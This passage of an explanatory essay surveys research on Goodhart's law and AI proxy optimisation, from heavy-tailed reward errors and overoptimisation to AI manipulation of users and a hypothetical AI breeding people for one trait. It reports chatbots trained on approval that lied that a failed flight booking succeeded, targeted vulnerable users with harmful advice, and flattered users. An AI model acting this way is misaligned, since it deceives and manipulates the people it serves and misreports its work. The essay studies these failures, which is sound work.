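Developers commonly try to limit the harm from bad proxies by penalising a model for straying from its original behaviour, as measured by *KL divergence*. This is zero when the new policy gives every action the same probability as the old one, and grows as the probabilities move apart. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail when scores have a heavy tail. If the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³, for example, an AI can raise the average score by at least 1 by making scores above 10 happen a tenth of the time, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.37. Making scores above 1,000 happen a thousandth of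 the time also raises the average by at least 1, but gives a divergence of only about 0.013. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above *t* is e^(−*t*), the two divergences are about 0.68 and 0.99, so the more extreme strategy is penalised more. An AI told to keep society roughly as it is could therefore do something extreme to one person in 1,000 and leave everyone else alone.

To test whether real proxies have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues studied two open *reward models*, which are networks that predict how people would rate a language model's output. They examined the models' ratings of 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model, and searched for strings with unusually high ratings. The results mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. This is reassuring about two small models, but no search could cover the more than 10^2000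 possible strings.

Even light-tailed errors can separate a score from the trait it measures if they depend on that trait. Kwa and colleagues give an example that also works for resilience. Suppose the score is exact for anyone more than one standard deviation from average resilience and noisy for everyone in between. The noise averages zero at every level of resilience, so the score is unbiased. But if the noise has twice the standard deviation of resilience, the very highest scores all belong to people of middling resilience.

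*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. It proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning the difference between the measure and the target it stands for. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) combines these results. Optimisation stays useful if the target has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the target's, the benefit shrinks to zero and then turns into harm, sometimes without limit. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, so this pattern is not yet a general law.

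The benign case is quite possible for resilience. If a few people are extremely resilient and the errors are modest, the top scorers will be those people. Recovery time also can't go below zero days, so the score is bounded, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. But once thousands of people score zero days, the score can't distinguish resilient people from detached ones.

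### Leaving something out

Even a perfect measure of resilience fails if the creator also values something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), treating human value as a combination of attributes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found conditions under which every proxy that omits one attribute is catastrophic. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds, in its account of their work, that the problem arises when resources are used optimally, leaving nothing for whatever the AI ignores.

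For example, suppose resilience *r* and freedom *f* share a budget, so that *r* + *f* can't exceed 10. The creator's true value is log *r* + log *f*, using natural logarithms, and the AI's proxy is *r* alone. At the start, *r* and *f* are both 1, which leaves 8 of the budget unused.

| Resilience *r* | Freedom *f* | Value if log *r* + log *f* | Value if √*r* + √*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
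| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| 10 | 0 | falls without limit | 3.16 |
| 5 | 5 (the best split) | 3.22 | 4.47 |

The AI can raise resilience from 1 to 9 without reducing anyone's freedom, and the creator would be delighted. After that, any further increase in resilience reduces freedom. The next 0.9 units of resilience cancel the whole gain in value, and beyond that point the value can fall without limit.

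The last column changes one assumption, using square roots in place of logarithms. The AI still takes all the freedom, but the creator ends up with 3.16, which is below the best possible and well above the 2.00 at the start. So an omitted attribute and a full budget lead to disaster only if the creator also thinks no amount of resilience could make up for losing that attribute. Most people would say this about freedom, though perhaps not about everything they care about.

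Cross and colleagues report a 2026 criticism by the philosopher Sven Neth, who objected that the 2020 model covers only proxies that leave something out, and that a proxy could instead include every attribute in a simplified form. They found that such proxies can fail too. An AI that maximises 1.01*r* + *f* gives freedom almost as much weight as resilience, but it still puts all 10 units into resilience because each unit it moves there gains 0.01. An AI that maximises 0.9 log *r* + 0.1 log *f* puts 9 units into resilience and 1 into freedom, which is bad but survivable.

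Their theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If any point on the frontier is worth no more than some level *η* to the people, then some proxy that rewards every attribute still leads to a point worth no more than *η*. The theorem assumes that the possible outcomes are bounded and that value is continuous and increases with every attribute. The budget example illustrates the mechanism but isn't strictly a case of the theorem, because logarithms break the continuity at zero. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant run by an AI that optimises for both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. It could end up serving as many meals as possible to people who hate them.

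### How much an AI would need to be told

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a lower bound on how much information about the target a safe proxy must contain. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which reward an AI for outcomes regardless of how it brought them about, as a recovery score does.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two AIs. One acts with no knowledge of the world or of its designer's wishes, so it is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other understands the world perfectly and maximises an arbitrary objective. It is much more dangerous, because it will rearrange everything to suit a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold set between the outcomes these two AIs would produce.

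Their bound is

*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*v*, *q*).

*I* is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the target. *v* is the threshold, and *q* is roughly what the AI would achieve with an arbitrary objective. *D* is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *v* and one that does so with probability *q*. *p* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

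With *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. If the designer knew which outcomes would be possible, naming one good outcome would be enough. But the designer has to specify the proxy beforehand, and most of the outcomes on any list will turn out to be unattainable, so the list has to be long enough to include something the AI can do.

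Four million bits is half a megabyte. Each answer to a question such as "which of these two lives is better?" supplies at most one bit, so collecting them would take at least four million answers, which humanity could manage. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they guess at terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes, though nobody has measured either number.

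The bound is the biggest problem for an AI that serves a simulator, because the simulator answers no questions. Even if Habdank's list of wanted traits were entirely correct, it would provide less than a thousand bits of information about the simulator's wishes. If the list is a pure guess, it provides none, and an AI that maximised it would be maximising an arbitrary objective in the theory's sense.

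The theorem depends on strong assumptions, though. The AI must know how the world works and maximise a fixed proxy exactly, and which outcomes are good must be unrelated to which are attainable. The hardest assumption to accept is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. In reality, anyone who knows that a sixty-day recovery among friends is acceptable can guess that a fifty-nine-day one is too.

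Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into classes whose members all have the same value. The formula stays the same, but *p* becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable class. They argue that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, so *p* would still be tiny. That is plausible for narrow classes. But if the AI can nearly always reach one broad class, such as "people carry on much as they do now", then *p* is close to 1 and the bound shrinks from millions of bits to about four. The bound depends heavily on how broadly value generalises, which Marklund and colleagues mostly leave to future work.

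Cross and colleagues approach the same issue through accuracy. They consider an AI that is trained until its valuation of the world agrees with people's almost everywhere, and that then optimises without limit. Suppose the world has 1,000 possible states, and people consider none of them perfect. The AI agrees with people about 999 of them but mistakenly gives the worst one the highest possible rating. It passes any test that tolerates an error rate of 0.1%, then tries to bring about the worst state. In a railway example, two switches have four possible settings. The AI values three of them exactly as people do and gives its highest rating to the fourth, in which the trains crash.

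The problem is worse in a continuous world, where each state is a point with coordinates between 0 and 1 and value varies smoothly between states. Training ensures that the AI's valuation rarely differs from people's by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy always exists, however strict the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. Their proof takes the true valuation and adds a spike at the worst state, so thin that the test will hardly ever sample it. They note that such a spike is not a natural result of training, and that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, without estimating how likely one is.

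### Stopping before the measure breaks

In the budget example the AI did only good until *r* reached 9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton looked for a similar turning point in language models. To find it they needed to know the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is what people want. So they used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, and trained other reward models on its ratings to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and tracked the gold score.

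At first both scores rose. As optimisation continued, the gold score peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with the curve

gold reward = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the gold reward is 1 when *d* is 1. It peaks at about 1.36 when *d* is near 2.7, and is back to zero when *d* is near 7.4. Nearly three quarters of the possible gain comes from the first unit of distance, and an optimiser that continues to 7.4 loses all of it.

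The experiment dates from 2022 and used models much weaker than today's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought them too weak to game a proxy on purpose, so they did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart and advised caution about extrapolating. The gold standard was also a network, so the curve describes the gap between two networks' scores. Still, the experiment showed the rise and fall directly. Kwa and colleagues later asked why it happened, given that the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. Their best explanation is that error and true value aren't independent, because the features that inflate a reward model's score also tend to make the answer worse. They also allow that the 2022 models may have had heavier tails.

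Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the policies that look best to an AI with no information, and limit how far it may move from them. This limit depends on a setting *λ*, which they interpret as optimisation pressure. They assume that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that there is some chance the starting policies differ in how good they really are. Under these assumptions, for any amount of information above zero, there is some proxy and some level of pressure with which the AI does better than it would with no information.

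In the resilience example, suppose an AI has to choose between better sick pay and a national programme of cold showers, and initially knows nothing about either. Weak evidence that sick pay works better is enough to justify a modest shift towards it, but it would be a terrible basis for redesigning humanity.

The theorem is an existence result and gives no way to set *λ*. Maier and colleagues think nobody can know where to set it, because the breaking point depends on the error between the proxy and the true goal. Measuring that error would require writing down the true goal, which would make the proxy unnecessary. They conclude that AI developers need a principled limit on optimisation, with a safety margin. They also call the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. This argument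 is weaker, since not knowing the error's tail is a reason for caution but not evidence that the tail is heavy.

### Which proxies survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much bolder conclusion in *Value is Fragile* (2009), years before any of these theorems. He claimed that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human morals would contain almost nothing of worth, because losing any one of several things would be enough to ruin it. A future without novelty might repeat its best day forever, one without contact with reality might leave people living in pleasant illusions, and one without consciousness might have every outward sign of flourishing but nobody there to enjoy it. He also expected that slightly altering an exact description of worthwhile happiness would make the value of the resulting world drop fast.

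The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are particular kinds of small difference, because each deletes something central. An AI that gave sleep slightly too much weight in its idea of resilience would also have slightly wrong values, but it isn't obvious that anything dreadful would follow.

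Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found. The right values and slightly wrong ones agree within a limited range of options. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger range, where they stop agreeing, so the world that ranks best by the wrong values is, on average, no better by the right ones than a world picked at random. Carlsmith points out that the argument isn't conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

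Carlsmith then applies to people the argument that any difference in values is fatal under enough optimisation. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian mainly wants an end to suffering. They would agree about nearly every decision in an ordinary week, but given unlimited power, one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it of life. If the argument holds, a world remade by your kindest neighbour would be worthless to you, and so might one remade by yourself ten years from now. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would do far better than that. If he is right, either the differences between people are of a harmless kind or the argument proves less than it appears to. Knowing which may help show what differences in an AI's values would be harmless. We can't settle the question from history, because nobody has ever had the power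 to remake everything as they wished.

The mathematics partly supports the doubters. In the 1,000-state world, suppose that people consider 50 of the states perfect and don't value all the others equally. A fully catastrophic proxy must then get all 50 wrong as well as the worst state, so a test that allows errors in fewer than 51 states rules it out. When people find many futures acceptable rather than one, a less accurate proxy is enough to avoid full catastrophe. Cross and colleagues also mention "sturdy" sets of outcomes, where every point on the frontier is good and no proxy that rewards every attribute can do serious harm, although they consider such sets unnatural.

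Maximising a proxy can also do little harm if the proxy has a ceiling. Carlsmith raises the possibility that people's selfish wants might be satisfied at some point, and asks whether an AI's values could be made to level off in the same way. Suppose the AI in the budget example counts resilience only up to 6. It gains nothing from spending more, so it can leave the other 4 units for freedom. If it does, the true value is log 24, or about 3.18, against a best possible 3.22. But the proxy still omits freedom, so the AI has no reason to preserve it. If the AI is unsure of its measurements, it may also spend more than 6 on resilience to be safe.

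The plain recovery score has few of these advantages. It omits most of what a creator might want, and the AI in the example raises it as high as it can. Its errors also aren't independent of the target. Detachment and dishonesty are among the easiest ways to get a very fast recovery, and they probably destroy some of the strength the score was meant to measure. The light-tailed guarantee doesn't cover errors that depend on the target, however well the score worked when the AI used it only to hand out sick pay.

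## Why an optimiser changes people instead of serving them

An AI optimising for faster recovery can help existing people, change them, or replace them with people who recover faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that simply helping them is almost never the most effective option.

The argument applies to any creator, but the evidence comes almost entirely from chatbots, where the creator is a developer and part of the score comes from users' ratings.

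### The farming argument

The symmetry-loving AI in the supplement to their book would treat people as farmers treat hens, and farmers can do animals a lot of harm without wishing them any. Some modern meat chickens have breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Breeders kept whichever birds gave more meat, and the lameness was an unintended result. Even farmers who are fond of their cattle choose the animals' mates, because much of the farm's future income depends on the offspring. An AI that counts recovery days would have the same reason to care who marries whom.

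Yudkowsky and Soares direct the argument at plans that rely on a nice-sounding goal, and resilience is one such goal. Their example is xAI, founded by Elon Musk, whose stated plan was to make an AI care above all about truth and curiosity, on the grounds that humans produce truths and are interesting. They answer that any concrete measure of truth-seeking has a maximum, and the people now alive won't be anywhere near it. They think the plan appeals because people assume that one virtue brings others, so that an AI that values truth will also bring freedom.

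The supplement makes clear that the argument works only if the AI wants nothing else for people. Hens get better conditions when somebody with power cares about hens as well as eggs, and an AI that cared directly about human welfare might treat people well. The supplement concludes that an AI would have to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well, though a little may not be enough.

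Suppose a free life uses 10 units of resources, yields 6 units of the trait and has a welfare of 5. A farmed life uses 1 unit, yields 8 of the trait and has a welfare of −5. With 1,000 units, the AI can support 100 free people (600 of the trait, 500 of welfare) or 1,000 farmed ones (8,000 of the trait, −5,000 of welfare). If it gives welfare a tenth of the weight it gives the trait, the free population is worth 650 and the farmed one 7,500. The AI chooses free people only when welfare counts for more than about 1.35 times as much as the trait. If the farmed lives were barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, their total welfare would be 1,000, compared with 500 for the free people, so no amount of concern for total welfare would make the AI choose the free population. To choose it, the AI would have to care about the particular people who exist, or about their freedom.

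### Changing the person who gives the score

An AI can also keep the same people and change what they think. This is an option whenever the score depends on their mental state, such as their mood or their opinion of the AI.

Suppose an AI maximises how highly a man rates its help, minus the resources it uses. He rates the present help 6. Better help would earn an 8 but use 4 units of resources. Using 1 unit, the AI could instead condition him to rate the present help 9, perhaps by persuading him that it's unreasonable to expect more.

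| What the AI does | Cost | Net score if his later self judges | Net score if his earlier self judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as now | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives better help | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conditions him | 1 | 8 | 5 |

If the later self judges the result, the AI conditions him. The earlier self gets the same help as before, which he still values at 6, but the conditioning subtracts 1, leaving 5. He may also object to the conditioning itself, which would lower the total further.

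The man doesn't get better help under either judge, because it costs more than it adds. But suppose each cost occurs only once and the effects last three months. By the earlier self's standards, better help is now worth 3 × 8 − 4 = 20, against 18 for carrying on and 17 for conditioning, so the AI improves its help. By the later self's standards, conditioning is worth 26 and still wins, and the longer period gives the AI an even stronger reason to choose it.

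*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of this. The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is a Markov decision process, in which one fixed reward function assigns a value to every action. Carroll and colleagues add *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. The AI's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world. The value of an event then depends on *θ*, and often no plan is best under every *θ*.

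One natural objective is to let people judge each moment as they live it. The AI then maximises

*R*(*θ*₀, *s*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*θ*₁, *s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *R*(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *a*ₙ),

where *s* is the state of the world and *a* is the AI's action at each step. (The full version also includes the state that follows.) Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this when they add up clicks, since each click comes from the user as he or she is at that moment.

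In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores 100. After two steps the total is zero, and from the third step on the system scores higher by converting him, even though Bob would never have wanted this before he was converted.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of standards, whom the AI can move irreversibly from one to the other. If his long-run average rating after the change can exceed the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. The man in the table meets this condition, because 9 is more than 8. Even if conditioning him subtracted 100 rating points instead of 1, its total rating would overtake that of better help after 96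 months.

Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent manipulation. It rules out manipulation that works slowly, but it also makes the system ignore the delayed harm from manipulation that works quickly. Clickbait, for example, wins the next click but later erodes users' trust in the site, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

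### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation the AI should maximise. Several of them fail on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek longs to be a poet, although he knows it won't make him happy. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would hate living as a poet.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
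|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and still makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he or she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop further, and still fails Derek |
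| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how he or she changes | Often leaves the AI doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Chooses clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has declared correct | Requires somebody to choose it, and pursuing it can turn the person into someone else |
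| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which a plan has if every version of the person would do at least as well under it as if the AI did nothing. From the plans that qualify, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, since his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But a Bob who believed them would object to any plan that kept them from him, so the only plan left is to do nothing.

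The table shows why letting the earlier self judge isn't right in general, though it looked right in the 6, 8 and 9 example. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient, Charlie, wants and serves those wants indefinitely. If Charlie starts out endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot will keep encouraging it, even if he would have come to question it by himself.

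These examples are all tiny and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI already knows how people evaluate things and how that changes, and they reasonably argue that the difficulty is therefore not just a lack of information. The same numbers can also describe a different story about Bob, in which the influence may seem welcome. He might, for example, hate his first piano lessons and come to love the piano. A formula that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish this example from the one about conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

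An AI that maximises a trait for its creator has in effect chosen the privileged reward, but with the creator as the privileged judge instead of some version of the person. Bob's opinion doesn't count before or after his conversion. Changing people is also the AI's goal rather than a side effect of pursuing good ratings, because the trait it maximises is a state of people.

### Incentives and intentions

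*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a system's incentive to change people from any plan to do so. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For a recommender rewarded for a month of clicks, the posts it shows today can change what the user likes, and so what the user clicks next week. Designers can try to hide this causal path from the system during training, but the path exists even if the system never exploits it, which may happen because of too little data, too little capacity or bad luck in training.

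*Intent*, in their sense, requires something that works like reasoning or planning about how the influence serves a goal. They don't claim that the system has a mind. One could test for intent by changing how people respond to a tactic. The influence looks planned if the system switches to another tactic that still influences them, but was probably incidental if the system continues as before.

They also consider covertness and harm as possible parts of manipulation. Covertness matters because people can resist an attempt to change their minds only if they know about it. The AI in the resilience example has both the incentive and the intent, but it may see no need to hide its breeding programme. An open programme would be much worse than most manipulation, but it wouldn't count as manipulation if covertness is essential.

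For recommender systems, the incentive to change people is much better established than the effect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues count clickbait among the documented cases of undesirable influence, but it is evidence only that a system can exploit tastes users already have. It is harder to show that a system changed those tastes. According to the 2023 paper, outsiders need the owner's permission to study a deployed system properly, and owners rarely give it when the results might embarrass them.

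### Serving stated intentions

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that even an AI that does only what people ask would gradually take away their control over their own lives. People's intentions come partly from their surroundings, which increasingly include the AI, but most accounts of alignment treat those intentions as a fixed input that the AI must match. Intentions are easier to satisfy when people want fewer and more predictable things, so the paper predicts that an AI trying to satisfy them will end up producing such people, without needing to lie, disobey or seek power.

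Suppose a woman likes walking and swimming equally and asks an assistant what to do each evening. It suggests whichever has gone better so far, and she usually agrees. One wet walk in the first week may be enough for it to favour swimming. After that it learns little about walking, because she hardly ever walks. A year later she thinks of herself as a swimmer. The assistant gave her what she wanted every evening, but she came to prefer swimming because it rained on one early walk.

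Mitelut and colleagues simulate this kind of process with agents that receive recommendations and learn from the difference between the reward they expected and the reward they got. The simulated AI is truthful and never coerces anybody, yet small random biases can grow and narrow the agents' choices. When the AI can also affect values, it can change them drastically even if its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. A weak push in a constant direction can add up when the other influences don't all point the same way. However, the simulated environments are very simple, and the results show only that agency can decline, which is less than the paper's title claims.

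Mitelut and colleagues expect some readers to reply that people obviously intend to keep control of their lives, so an AI that respected their intentions would preserve that control. But this intention can change along with people's other intentions. They therefore want AI systems to treat preserving agency as a separate goal, and suggest a hard limit on how far an AI may influence values. The limit seems a better idea than the separate goal. They also want AI systems rather than people to judge how much agency people will have in future, because people may feel in control when they aren't. But an AI would then be scoring and optimising agency like any other trait, and the AI could raise the score by changing people.

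### Chatbots that train on approval

The first detailed experiments on this used simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. It talked with the simulated users, who gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made the approved answers more likely and the others less likely. The researchers then repeated the cycle with the new version.

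Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways to please users. It encouraged drug use and violence when a user wanted encouragement. When its flight-booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, since the user couldn't see the error. In another version, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations would reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details, gave them bad advice and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity didn't detect this.

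Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by adding safety data to the training mix, but it helped very little, even when it made up 75% of the mix. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

When one of the trained models had a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so they are poor evidence that it believed its justifications. They do show that a model can talk about people's welfare while manipulating them.

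These chatbots mostly found susceptible people rather than making people susceptible. They came closest to changing anyone in conversations with users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues, who programmed them to react this way, call the set-up unrealistic. The models are also now very old by the standards of the field.

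A milder version soon happened by accident, with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the chatbot's new memory feature strengthened the effect.

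Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had rated it well. So people's ratings helped produce the flattery in training and then helped get it past the final check. This is good evidence that optimising for approval can separate approval from helpfulness at a very large scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The episode isn't evidence that the update changed those people, because the update lasted only a few days and OpenAI's published explanation is about the model's behaviour.

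### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on people. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the writer of every one of these posts had behaved badly. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. In one case, which The Decoder describes, somebody had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that you're meant to take it home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

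In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read an AI's reply, which either took their side or agreed with the human verdict. In another, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned one kind of AI. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Sycophantic AI compared with the other AI | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
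|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic AI's answers about 9% higher in both experiments. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They report that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI is enough to reduce people's willingness to take responsibility.

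This is almost a small version of the 6, 8 and 9 example. The AI that changed people's view of themselves was rated higher than the one that might have helped them. But participants answered straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next morning. They reported what they were willing to do, and the experiments didn't check whether they apologised. The comparison is also between two AIs, so part of the gap may come from the less flattering one making people doubt themselves. The word "dependence" in the title is based on people's stated willingness to return, which is much weaker than what most readers will take the word to mean.

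### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens when people use chatbots for their own purposes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

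Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. In the most common pattern, users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the AI confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

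Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and users who had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had ended relationships over a conspiracy theory that the AI had endorsed. Others immediately regretted sending a message that the AI had written. These rates are probably too low, because the study could count only people who returned to the same conversation and wrote about what they had done. The AI's grades also fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but this is a loose test of agreement because there are only four levels.

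The ratings follow the pattern Cheng and colleagues found. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had already adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values, presumably because many of them had noticed. Low approval therefore warns only of harms that people can see, and someone whom an AI had successfully conditioned wouldn't see any.

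One result counts against the simplest account, in which selecting for approval pushes a chatbot towards disempowering people. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering, so at least on those prompts, selecting for that model's scores wouldn't push a chatbot either way.

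The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been changing, but it could also be that more vulnerable users had started to give ratings, or that users had become more willing to confide. The study didn't follow individuals across conversations, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Some people in the study still held a false belief after acting on it, which suggests that some effects outlast the exchange that caused them, though nobody knows by how much.

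Researchers could test this directly by having two groups rate the same set of answers before and after several months of using a chatbot. The first group's chatbot would be trained on approval, and the second group's would be trained some other way. If the first group's rating rose from 6 to 9 and the second group's didn't, the approval-trained chatbot would have changed the people judging it.

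## Farming: breeding a population for one trait

Unlike a chatbot, which can change only people who already exist, an AI that farms people decides who will be born. Animal breeders have spent about a century learning to predict the results of such decisions. Their method needs only a measurable trait that runs in families, whoever the creator is.

### One generation of selection

*Heritability*, written *h*², is the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from inherited differences. If recovery time had a heritability of, say, 0.5, half the variation would come from people's genes and half from everything else, such as friends, jobs and luck. Heritability also depends on circumstances. If everyone got the same sick pay, people's situations would differ less and heritability would rise, even though nobody's genes had changed.

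The *selection intensity*, *i*, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents beat the population average. On a bell curve, choosing the top 20% gives an intensity of 1.4. The *breeder's equation* predicts the next generation's gain:

*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *S* is the parents' lead in the trait's own units.

Suppose recovery takes 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the AI lets only the fastest 20% have children. These parents recover in 32 days on average, which is 28 days, or 1.4 standard deviations, faster than the population average. Their children average 46 days, a gain of 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 standard deviations, because the parents pass on only half of their advantage through their genes.

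The AI would also change traits it never looked at. Suppose the strength of people's attachments has a heritability of 0.3 and a *genetic correlation* of −0.3 with quick recovery, so that genes that speed up recovery tend to weaken attachment. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the formula for this *correlated response*:

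*CR* = *i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *r* × *σ*₂.

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, *r* is the genetic correlation and *σ*₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait. The result is 1.4 × 0.71 × 0.55 × (−0.3), or a loss of about 0.16 standard deviations. After one generation, the average person would have weaker attachments than 56% of the original population, a change few people would notice. After five generations at the same rate, the figure would be 79%.

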